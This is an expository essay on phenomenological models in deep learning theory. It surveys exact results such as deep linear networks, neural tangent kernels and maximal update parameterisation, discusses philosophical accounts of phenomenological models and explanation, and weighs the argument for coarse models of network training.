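# Phenomenological models in deep learning theory

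## What a theory of deep learning has to explain, and where exact derivation stops

In deep learning theory, a phenomenological model is a simplified account of how neural networks train and behave. Theorists pick a few coarse quantities and choose rules for them that reproduce experimental results, rather than deriving the rules from the network's equations. In a first-principles derivation, they deduce a network's behaviour from its architecture, training rule and data, and state every approximation they make. Such derivations exist for several simplified kinds of network but not for the networks people use in practice, which is the main reason for building phenomenological models.

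### The parts of a deep learning system

A neural network is a function that combines many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. One common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Neurons arranged in parallel form a layer, and a deep network has several layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the list of numbers that one of them produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that depth.

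The weights in all these sums are the adjustable part, and large networks have hundreds of billions of them. Training starts from random weights and a collection of examples, the training data, each of which pairs an input with a desired output: a photograph with its label, say, or a stretch of text with the word that comes next. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little way in that direction. In practice each step uses only a small random subset of the data, a mini-batch, which makes the step cheap and slightly random. This is stochastic gradient descent. With θ for all the weights together, η for the step size (the learning rate) and L_B for the loss on mini-batch B, the rule is

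θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L_B(θ(t))

One pass through the training data is an epoch. Practitioners then judge the network on test data, which they have kept out of training.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by fourteen theorists, reduces a deep learning system to four components: architecture, data, task and learning rule. All four can be inspected, and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every training step. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, contrast this unusual starting point for a science with the study of steam, where the existence of molecules was once a controversial conjecture. Engineers put the neurons into the network themselves, so the microscopic laws were never in doubt. But nobody can tell directly from those laws why the trained network computes one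 function and not another.

Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. Roberts and Yaida illustrate this complexity by writing the trained network as a Taylor series around its random starting weights. The series has infinitely many terms, and more of them matter the further training moves the weights. Because the starting weights are random, every term is a random function, and the terms depend on one another. The final weights come from a long nonlinear iteration that depends on the starting weights, the training algorithm and the particular training examples. A general solution would have to handle all of this at once.

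### What needs explaining

Gradient descent usually doesn't get stuck when training deep networks, although *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) notes that on classical grounds it should. In linear regression the loss is a bowl with a single lowest point, so going downhill is bound to work. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, plateaus and saddle points (flat places that still have a way down). Gradient descent seems to succeed anyway partly because bad minima are rare in very high dimensions and the randomness of mini-batches helps the weights leave saddle points. Another conjecture is that when weights far outnumber examples, the good minima join into large connected regions. Theorists have proved that gradient descent reaches or comes close to a global minimum for some heavily over-parameterised networks. But networks that violate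 the conditions of those proofs often work well too, so the proofs cannot be the full explanation.

A theory should also explain what a network learns and in what order. Training curves often show long plateaus followed by sudden improvement, and networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The objects of interest are features, the properties of the input that a network learns to detect and use without anyone programming them in.

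A theory of deep learning also has to explain generalisation, which is success on examples outside the training data. A large network can fit random labels, yet the same kind of network does well on test data after training on real ones. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that older kernel methods share this puzzle. As the number of parameters grows, test error can also fall, climb to a peak where the model can only just fit every training example, and then fall again, which older statistics did not anticipate. Lavie and colleagues reproduce this "double descent" by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve, so it does not require a neural network. In that linear setting the explanation is known. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly, and the polynomials are scaled so that this favours low-degree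 terms. Many theorists suspect that deep networks have a similar bias towards simple functions, but they have made it precise only in special cases.

### One complete derivation

The review chapter *Neural networks* (2023) describes the "gold standard" for a theory of deep learning as an exact formula for training and test error throughout training, for networks of any depth and data of any structure. The closest results are for deep linear networks, which have multiple layers but no activation functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the case of two layers of weights in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

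The network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices. It is trained on squared error, with a learning rate small enough to treat training as continuous in time. The weight changes then depend on the data only through the correlations among the inputs and the correlations between inputs and outputs. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which are transformed so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This leaves only the input–output correlations, which the singular value decomposition splits into separate modes. Each mode links one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs, with a strength s.

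A later paper by the same three authors, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), gives a more intuitive example of modes. The inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as "can move", "can fly" and "has petals". One mode separates animals from plants, and others separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. The animal–plant mode is stronger than these finer ones because it accounts for more of the data.

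Now choose starting weights so that every mode has its own direction in the hidden layer and does not interfere with the rest. Each mode then comes down to two numbers, its weight p in the first layer and its weight q in the second. The strength that the network has learned so far is the product a = pq, and the mode's share of the loss is ½(s − pq)². Gradient descent gives

dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  dq/dt = p(s − pq)

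with time in units of one over the learning rate. Multiplying the first equation by p and the second by q gives the same right-hand side twice, so p² − q² never changes. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and p² = q² = a. The product rule then yields

da/dt = q(dp/dt) + p(dq/dt) = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

The factor a on the right is what makes learning slow at first. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weight, so when both weights are tiny neither can grow quickly. The factor (s − a) stops the growth once the network has matched the target. From a starting value a₀ the solution is an S-shaped curve,

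a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

which reaches half its final height at t = (1/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). For two modes with s = 4 and s = 1, both starting from 0.01, this gives t = 0.75 and t = 2.3.

| Time | Learned strength, s = 4 | Learned strength, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 2.3 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
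| 4.0 | 4.00 | 0.97 |

When the stronger mode is half-learned, the weaker one is about 4% learned. In a network with a single weight matrix, each mode instead follows db/dt = s − b, and both modes pass the halfway point at about t = 0.69. The staggered order therefore comes from multiplying two layers together and doesn't require nonlinear neurons.

The formula is also somewhat accurate when its assumptions don't hold. Saxe and colleagues simulated training on 32 input patterns with a tree-like structure, using linear networks that started from small random weights, where the modes do compete, and nonlinear networks with the S-shaped tanh activation. The predicted curves approximated both reasonably well. Saxe and colleagues also extended the theory to deeper linear networks and trained some with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As predicted, the number of training steps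 levelled off as depth increased, provided that the starting weights kept the modes separate.

The exact solutions require restrictive assumptions, though. A linear network can represent only what a single matrix can, however many layers it has, so it performs poorly on hard problems. The inputs must be whitened, which raw images and text are not. Constructing the special starting weights exactly requires the singular value decomposition of the correlations that the network has yet to learn. Saxe and colleagues think the good match with tanh networks probably depends on the task, and they do not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network has entered its nonlinear regime.

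### Infinitely wide networks, with and without feature learning

A second route to exact results keeps the activation functions and makes the hidden layers infinitely wide. It relies on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, take the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights, once at x and once at x′, and form their dot product:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

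This number measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In an ordinary network K changes as the weights change, which makes the equations hard to solve. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers widen, K approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the starting weights, and in that limit it stays constant throughout training. With a squared loss, the network's output then obeys a linear equation. The error splits into components, one for each eigenvector of K on the training data. A component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so the components with the largest eigenvalues shrink fastest.

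The kernel stays constant because the change in the output is spread over so many neurons. As the width grows, the change in each hidden neuron's activity shrinks towards zero, but together these changes still move the output as much as the task requires. The hidden representations therefore stay as they were at random initialisation, and the network fits the data without learning any features.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behaviour lazy training and traced it to a choice of scaling, which is often implicit. They also found that convolutional networks, then the standard architecture for images, performed worse when trained in the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning. This is fairly strong evidence against treating the tangent kernel as the theory of practical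 networks, even if it describes the limit well.

A different scaling restores feature learning. Roughly, lazy networks divide their output by the square root of the width. Dividing by the width instead means the weights must move further to change the output by the same amount, so the hidden features change too. Theorists call this the rich regime. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment of Chizat's that shows both regimes in a network of 200 hidden neurons trained to imitate a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the directions of the three target neurons, while with a multiplier of 30 they barely move, although the loss still falls. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out how to scale the weights and learning rate so that every layer of a deep network learns features as its width goes to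 infinity.

The rich limit is closer to practice but much harder to solve, even when its equation is known. For two-layer networks, a single nonlinear equation for the whole population of neurons replaces the fixed kernel. This equation describes how the neurons are distributed in a space whose dimension grows with the size of the input.

### What remains underived

Real networks have finite width, which Roberts and Yaida account for by adding corrections to the infinite-width limit in powers of one over the width. The first correction restores some feature learning and a dependence on the training algorithm, both of which the lazy limit lacks. The approximation is good when the ratio of depth to width is small. When the ratio is large, networks vary so much from one random initialization to the next that no such description exists.

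The difficulties return quickly even in a two-layer network. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (October 2026) train one such network to imitate another of the same shape on Gaussian noise inputs, letting the width and input dimension grow together. Early in training, two averaged quantities are enough to predict the loss. Then individual neurons specialise, each aligning with a particular neuron of the target network, and the equations for the averaged quantities no longer form a closed system. Zhou and colleagues can estimate when specialisation begins, but they find no comparably simple system for what follows. They keep the output-layer weights fixed and leave trainable output weights and deeper networks to future work.

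Gaussian noise is also very different from photographs or prose. A derivation needs a mathematical description of the data, and no formula is known for natural data. Simon and colleagues invite their readers to write down a function that tells dogs from cats given the pixel values; people use deep learning because such functions are so hard to write. Theorists can instead measure a few statistics of the data and hope that they suffice. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) do this for text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure how fast the correlation between two words (strictly, tokens) fades with the distance between them, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. From these statistics they predict, with no adjustable parameters, how quickly a language model's loss falls as its training data grows, and the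 prediction matches experiments on two collections of text. The result is impressive, but it covers only one exponent and does not describe the course of training or the features inside the model.

There is still no derivation for the case that matters most in practice, a deep, nonlinear network of finite size trained on natural data. Linear networks leave out nonlinearity, the tangent kernel leaves out feature learning, and Zhou and colleagues leave out both depth and natural data. Public discussion reflected this gap late in 2026, when the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman published the essay *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026). Simon and colleagues list a solvable model of deep nonlinear learning and a theory of natural data among the field's open problems. They expect solutions within a decade, but acknowledge that many researchers doubt such a theory is possible.

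## What makes a model phenomenological

A theorist can write down rules that behave roughly as networks do without deriving them. Su (2021) takes this approach in *Neurashed* because it is unclear how to develop a theory of deep learning from first principles. The model, also called Neurashed, is a graph whose nodes represent features. Each node has an amplification factor, a number that grows by a fixed rule whenever the current training examples activate the node, and otherwise shrinks or stays the same. Su did not derive this rule from gradient descent. The growth agrees with earlier analyses of simple hierarchical models, and the shrinking imitates techniques such as weight decay, which keep a network's weights small.

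Neurashed is a phenomenological model because Su chose its rules to reproduce observed behaviour and did not derive them from the underlying equations. (This sense of the word differs from Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, the philosophical study of conscious experience.) A trained network can also serve as a phenomenological model of, for example, a disease or the weather. Termine, Ratti and Facchini make that comparison in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* and argue that engineers can build such networks with little or no theory of the subject. In deep learning theory, the network is the thing being modelled, and the model is simpler than the network.

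### Rival definitions

Philosophers of science define "phenomenological" in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, a common definition covers models that represent only the observable properties of their targets and postulate no hidden mechanisms. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, trace this sense to the logical positivists and attribute it to Nancy Cartwright. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Cartwright herself leans towards the usage of physicists, who contrast phenomenological laws with fundamental ones, whether or not the quantities involved are observable.

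Observability is a poor test of whether a model of deep learning is phenomenological. Experimenters can record every weight and gradient, so the exact equations of gradient descent contain only observable quantities and would pass the test. Neurashed would probably fail, because nobody knows what an amplification factor corresponds to in a real network. Su leaves open whether a node corresponds to a filter in a convolutional network or to something else.

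Ernan McMullin proposed in 1968 that phenomenological models are those independent of theory. Some models fit this definition, such as the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, which needs only differential equations and common-sense assumptions about predation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the definition too strong, since many phenomenological models borrow laws from a theory without following from it. The liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, for example, takes surface tension from hydrodynamics and charge from electrodynamics.

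Philosophers have argued longest over the model of superconductivity that the brothers Fritz and Heinz London published in 1935. Potters, in *Stabilization of Phenomenon and Meaning*, goes through its construction. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and in 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that it also expels magnetic fields. Earlier models had assumed that an electric field E accelerates the current density J, so that Λ(dJ/dt) = E, where Λ is a constant of the material. Combining this with Faraday's law, one of Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, gives

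d/dt (∇ × ΛJ + H/c) = 0

where H is the magnetic field and c is the speed of light. The quantity in brackets can never change, but it can have any value, so a metal could keep whatever field it had when it became superconducting. Meissner and Ochsenfeld's experiment contradicted this. The Londons therefore set the bracket to zero:

∇ × ΛJ = −H/c

Together with the rest of Maxwell's equations, this implies that a magnetic field decays exponentially within about 10⁻⁵ cm of the surface, which agrees with the experiment.

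Cartwright, Shomar and Suárez (1995), in *The tool box of science*, used this case to argue that phenomena, not theory, drive model building. Electromagnetism does not require the bracket to be zero, so the choice looks ad hoc on theoretical grounds. Steven French and James Ladyman replied that Maxwell's equations are central to the derivation, so the model was hardly independent of theory. Suárez and Cartwright (2007), in *Theories*, were still defending the example and counted eight papers and a book against them.

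Potters thinks both sides have the history wrong. Both assume that the Londons learned from Meissner and Ochsenfeld's result that a superconductor is a kind of diamagnet, a material that repels magnetic fields, and that this insight led to the new equation. But diamagnetism comes up only at the end of the 1935 paper, and Fritz London later said that thermodynamic work by Cornelius Gorter and Hendrik Casimir had been decisive.

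Much of the philosophical disagreement disappears if one considers each step separately. The Londons borrowed Maxwell's equations and deduced the exponential decay, but they postulated that the bracket is zero, based on experiments. That step is essential and they had no derivation for it, which is enough to make the model phenomenological, however much theory the other steps use.

The Londons had no microscopic theory of superconductivity from which to derive their equation, whereas deep learning theorists know the underlying equations exactly but cannot solve them. Nuclear physicists face a more similar problem. Quantum chromodynamics is the fundamental theory of the strong force, but it is so hard to apply to a nucleus that physicists build simpler phenomenological models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the drawback that such a model, strictly speaking, contradicts the theory.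 Neurashed likewise contradicts gradient descent. Its active nodes grow at every step, even when it already classifies the example almost perfectly, but gradient descent makes smaller changes as the error disappears.

### Toy models, limits, replicas and mechanisms

A toy model is a deliberately small system that researchers can study in full. In physics, it has to account for phenomena that nature has fixed. Liu points out in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* that AI researchers can simplify the data as well as the network. Liu counts everything except a complex network on complex data as a toy. A toy network usually trains by ordinary gradient descent, so researchers don't have to postulate its rules, but a large network may not do the same thing for the same reason.

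Liu describes a student who noticed a curious behaviour in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. The student reproduced it in a small network on two-dimensional data, but couldn't tell whether the cause was the same, and the measurement used on the small network did not transfer to the diffusion model. Liu advised interpolating between the two by changing one thing at a time, such as keeping the large network but cutting its data to ten images.

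Theorists reach a solvable limit by letting some quantity in the exact equations become infinite or zero. The tangent kernel describes one such limit, in which networks are lazy and their layers are infinitely wide. Its rules follow from the network's equations, so it is not phenomenological. The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed that, for us to learn about real systems from ideal ones, a system's behaviour must get closer to the behaviour at the limit as the system itself gets closer to the limit. Lazy networks meet this condition as they widen, but practical networks that learn features are too far from the limit for this to help much.

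The replica method is easy to mistake for phenomenological modelling because it isn't rigorous. Physicists have used it, for example, to work out how well a single artificial neuron learns to imitate another from random examples. They define a quantity Z, a sum over all possible weights in which those that fit the examples better count for more, and they need the average of ln Z over the random examples. Averaging a logarithm is hard, so they use the identity

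⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (n→0) (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n

and compute ⟨Zⁿ⟩ for whole numbers n, as if there were n copies, or replicas, of the neuron. They then assume that the resulting formula still holds as n shrinks to zero, which is the step without a proof. But the model has an exact definition, and nobody adjusts it to match experiments. If the answer is wrong, the fault is in the mathematics. Mathematicians have since proved a number of replica formulas by other means.

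A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does and how they are organised. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations inside trained networks. For example, they have found components of language models that locate an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology, and want the theory of training to be more like physics. A phenomenological model does not have to identify parts, although the case for it is stronger if someone later finds parts that correspond to its variables.

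### Three hard cases

Asking what the modeller postulates, deduces and fits to data helps classify borderline models. The table lists the answers for the London equations, neurashed and three harder cases.

| Model | Postulates | Deductions | Fitted quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| London equations | No field stays frozen in | Fields die away below the surface | Λ, for each material |
| Neurashed | The graph, and rules for activation, growth and shrinkage | Which features come to dominate | None; the comparisons with networks are qualitative |
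| Fitted scaling law | A power-law form | Losses for sizes not yet tried | The exponent and other constants |
| Roberts and Yaida's effective theory | None beyond the network, its random starting weights and its training rule | Statistics of the trained networks | None |
| Ising model of a magnet | An energy for neighbouring spins | A phase transition | The strength of the coupling |

A scaling law relates a model's test loss to its size, its data or its training compute. "Empirical law" is a better name for it than "phenomenological model", because a fitted curve proposes no structure behind the numbers, though some people would call it phenomenological because nobody has derived the regularity it describes. A theorist might instead assume that the task consists of separate skills and that the network learns the most common ones first, then deduce a power law from how common the skills are.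 That would be a phenomenological model, because its parts and rules could be wrong even if the curve fits. Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction from the statistics of text is closer to a derivation, since it has no fitted constants.

Roberts and Yaida, whose book draws on research with Boris Hanin, call their approach an effective theory. In physics, an effective theory includes only the quantities that matter at one scale and has a stated range of validity. Many effective theories are also phenomenological. Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau, for example, based their theory of superconductivity on a postulated formula for the energy. Roberts and Yaida instead start from the network's definition and can estimate the size of the terms their expansion leaves out, so their theory is an approximate derivation from first principles.

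The Ising model has an exact definition too, but its relation to real magnets is looser. It represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each of which is +1 or −1, with energy

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J (no longer a current) is the strength of the coupling. Aligned neighbours have lower energy, and heat disturbs the alignment. On an infinite square grid the magnetisation disappears at a temperature of about 2.27 J/k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Lars Onsager derived this in 1944, so as mathematics the result is as solid as any. But the energy formula does not come from the quantum mechanics of electrons in iron. As a model of a particular magnet, the Ising model is phenomenological, and physicists have to get J from somewhere.

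If they choose J to give the right transition temperature, the model no longer predicts that temperature. But for any J, the magnetisation just below the transition on the square grid is proportional to the 1/8 power of the distance from the transition temperature. Measurements on a magnet made of effectively two-dimensional layers can therefore still contradict the model after the fit. So the same equations can be an exactly solved system, a toy model and a phenomenological model, depending on what someone uses them for.

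### Two meanings of "white-box"

Su calls neurashed a white-box model, but engineers usually use that term for a model derived from known physical laws. They fit a black-box model to measured inputs and outputs, and a grey-box model combines the two approaches. To predict the temperature of a room, an engineer could build a white-box model by writing down the heat flow through each wall. A straight line fitted to past temperatures and heater settings would be a black-box model, even though it has only two coefficients and anyone can read them.

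Su uses "white-box" to mean that the model is simple and its workings are open to inspection. A reader can follow an input through neurashed's graph, see which nodes it activates and work out which amplification factors will grow. A phenomenological model can be white-box in this sense, but not in the engineering sense, which requires a model to follow from basic laws.

The two meanings differ greatly for neural networks. Engineers know a network's exact equations, yet people still call it a black box because the whole is too complicated to reason about. Understanding every rule in neurashed also does not make it accurate, because real networks may not follow those rules.

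### Explaining or only describing

Philosophers disagree about whether phenomenological models can explain anything. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, surveys the dispute and takes part in it. Carl Craver argued in 2006 that models explain only when they describe mechanisms. His example was Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley drew on laws of physics and chemistry and used the model to derive many electrical features of neurons, but Craver considered it merely phenomenological because it did not describe the underlying mechanism accurately. David Kaplan later required that an explanatory model's variables correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism. By that standard, neurashed explains nothing until someone identifies what its nodes correspond to in a real network.

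On the other side, James Woodward holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. Bokulich adapts this to models, arguing that a model can explain if it shows this correctly and the modeller can justify where to trust it, even if it contains things that do not exist. For example, physicists explain certain peaks in the spectra of atoms in strong magnetic fields by matching each peak to a closed orbit of an electron, although in quantum mechanics electrons have no orbits. Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson object that only the mathematics of orbits contributes to the explanation. Bokulich answers that the physicists get their insight from the physical picture.

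Robert Batterman argues that some explanations need a falsehood. Drops of different liquids falling from different taps all have the same shape as they break off. The explanation depends on a singularity, a point where a quantity in the equations becomes infinite, which exists only if we treat the liquid as continuous. A more accurate molecular description has no such singularity. Michael Strevens argues instead that only the true parts of a model explain, and that the false parts just show which details make no difference.

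Siegel and Craver resolve part of the disagreement by asking what someone wants to explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, helps explain this event because it relates the temperature she changed to the balloon's volume. It does not explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates that fact more precisely. Explaining the expansion requires an account of the molecules. Craver therefore accepts that a phenomenological law can explain events, but not the regularity it describes.

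The distinction works well for deep learning. Su cites experiments in which networks trained with small batches did better on test data than networks trained with large ones. In neurashed, a large batch activates many nodes at once and strengthens them all, while small batches favour the features that many examples share and leave a sparser set of strong nodes. If batch size affects real features in this way, neurashed could explain why one training run generalised better than another, but not why gradient descent strengthens shared features, because Su built that strengthening into the model's rules.

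Su calls this account of batch size a hypothesis. Neurashed can reproduce the information bottleneck, a pattern in which a network first takes in information about its inputs and later discards what it doesn't need for the labels, but Su says that explaining how the pattern arises in real networks is beyond the paper's scope. This caution seems right because, as Bokulich warns, the same pattern can have very different causes in a model and in the world.

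## The argument for coarse models, premise by premise

The main defence of phenomenological models in deep learning is about timing. A coarse model can be useful now, while a full derivation may be years away. Su (2024), in *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories*, the revised version of the neurashed paper, argues along these lines. So do Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, who model a network's layers as a chain of blocks and springs, and Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*. None of them sets out the whole argument, but together they supply five premises:

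1. Nobody can yet derive the behaviour of realistic networks from first principles.
2. People who build and oversee networks need guidance before anyone can.
3. The large-scale behaviour of networks is regular and does not depend on most of their details.
4. A simple model can capture this behaviour if it keeps the essentials of the architecture, the optimiser and the data.
5. Building such models helps theorists reach the full theory.

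### What derivation can already do

The best evidence against the first premise is maximal update parameterisation (µP), a set of rules for adjusting the training settings as a network gets wider. It comes from Yang and Hu's analysis of infinitely wide networks that learn features. The learning rate that works best for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and trying several on the large one takes too much compute.

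A rough calculation shows where the rules come from. Suppose a hidden neuron has n inputs, each about 1 in size. The neuron adds up n products of a weight and an input. At the start the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so the positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum is about √n × 1/√n = 1. Now take one training step with Adam, an optimiser that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, however large or small its gradient. These changes are coordinated with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the sum changes by about ηn. If η stays fixed while the network widens, the change keeps growing and training becomes unstable. If η shrinks too quickly, the features stop changing. The change keeps the same size only if

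η = η₀/n

where η₀ does not depend on the width. An engineer who finds that 0.004 works best at a width of 256 should therefore use 0.00025 for the hidden layers at a width of 4,096. The input and output layers have their own rules.

In Simon and colleagues' results for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the best learning rate falls as width grows under the usual scaling but stays nearly constant under µP. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds some of this research, Simon compares the method to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how stresses change with size. Simon also says that µP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

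But µP accounts for only a small part of a network's behaviour. It gives the exponent in the rule but not η₀, which engineers still have to find by experiment on a small network. It also doesn't predict what the network will learn. The theory concerns the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain how well the method works at practical widths. The premise holds if it means that nobody can derive the whole behaviour of a realistic network. Theorists can still derive a useful rule without doing so, just as an engineer can use the Reynolds number to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without calculating the flow.

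### AI-written proofs and the missing description of data

AI may also soon do the deriving. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 groups of mathematical results from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which settles how well efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. After results like these, it would be rash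 to assume that a derivation will take decades just because people have found it hard.

So far the proofs have had little to do with deep learning. The web page *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science from the October release, and none of their titles concerns the training of deep networks. The two results closest to learning theory concern sampling from log-concave distributions, a well-behaved class that includes the bell curve, and the memory and number of examples needed for regression on Gaussian inputs. This is weak evidence on its own, since it depends on which problems OpenAI chose.

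A better reason for doubt is that the successes all solve what Aaronson calls "crisply-stated problems". Unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, the question of why language models generalise has no exact statement. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so any theorem about generalisation needs an assumption about the data. Someone has to compare that assumption with measurements of real text and photographs, because proof alone cannot show that they satisfy it. For natural data, the bottleneck therefore seems to be describing the data more than proving theorems about it.

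Other open problems are already well defined. For example, the two-layer network that Zhou and colleagues train on Gaussian noise has an exact definition, and an AI system might soon work out what the network does after its neurons specialise. AI systems can also run experiments, so they may help find a good description of data too.

Even then, people might not understand the answer. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the paper was so badly written it was "impossible to read it without AI help". The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. A derivation of a network's behaviour that was just as hard to read would make the first premise false, but people would still want a simple model to reason with. They could at least check that model against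 the derivation, which they can't do today.

### Who needs guidance, and how soon

Su's main argument for urgency is that even a theory that left many details of training obscure could save computing and human effort, while the mathematics for a complete theory may take years to develop. Liu complains more broadly that scaling laws have allowed the field to improve AI without understanding it, creating a "cognitive debt" that researchers will have to make up later. Simon and colleagues add that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

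The obvious objection is that trial and error has worked extremely well, and that engineers who want guidance can fit a curve. Simon told Imbue that large AI companies have teams measuring how each training setting should change with the others. Simon regards such fits as an early form of theory, but they are empirical laws and don't require a phenomenological model. Liu replies in *When should I use physics of AI?* that the era of major breakthroughs from blind tuning is largely over.

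Liu gives no measurements to support this, and AI has advanced so fast in 2026 that it is hard to believe a lack of theory is holding it back. The need for guidance is easier to defend where a fitted curve is little help. For instance, a curve fitted to networks trained with one optimiser may be no use for another. Safety is another such case, because people want to know how a network will behave in situations they haven't measured.

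Recent changes in interpretability research support the claim that people cannot wait for a full account. Anthropic's interpretability team used to seek a complete mechanistic account of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now gives priority to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

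Neither team is endorsing phenomenological models. Both study particular trained networks and want tools for inspecting them, whereas neurashed models training in general. Some researchers also think the outlook for detailed accounts has improved. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers gave up too early on reading networks neuron by neuron. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, there will be less need for coarse descriptions of what networks have learned, though not of how they learn it.

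Another objection is that people needn't develop a theory of deep learning because AI will understand itself first. Simon and colleagues give three answers: theory is already useful, breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and human oversight of AI requires a theory that humans can follow. They wrote this in April 2026, before the autumn's proofs, and their forecast about collaboration now looks less certain. The oversight argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on who finds the theory. It also favours simple models, because people have to be able to use them.

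### How regular networks are

A coarse model omits almost everything about a network, so it can work only if most of what it omits makes little difference. Physicists call it universality when systems that differ in detail behave alike on a large scale. Simon and colleagues collect evidence of something similar in deep learning. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. Convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images when researchers match their data, computing and training methods. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models.

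Shi and colleagues tested the kind of insensitivity that their own model depends on. They trained networks on handwritten digits and measured how much each layer helped to separate the classes. They varied the randomness of training in four ways, by corrupting the data and labels, changing the learning rate, randomly switching off neurons (dropout) and changing the batch size. In every case, more randomness made the layers near the input do more of the separation and the layers near the output do less. Four quite different interventions had the same kind of effect, which is a good reason to represent them all with a single noise term.

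Such regularities may be exceptional, however. Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple, general law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Their examples are the cases where a law was found. Liu's account of publishing suggests that the literature as a whole has the same bias. Liu says a new phenomenon that brings no gain in performance is publishable only if it recurs across many settings or is very surprising, and Liu has discarded many interesting observations that met neither condition. Anyone who judges from published papers will therefore think networks are more regular than they are.

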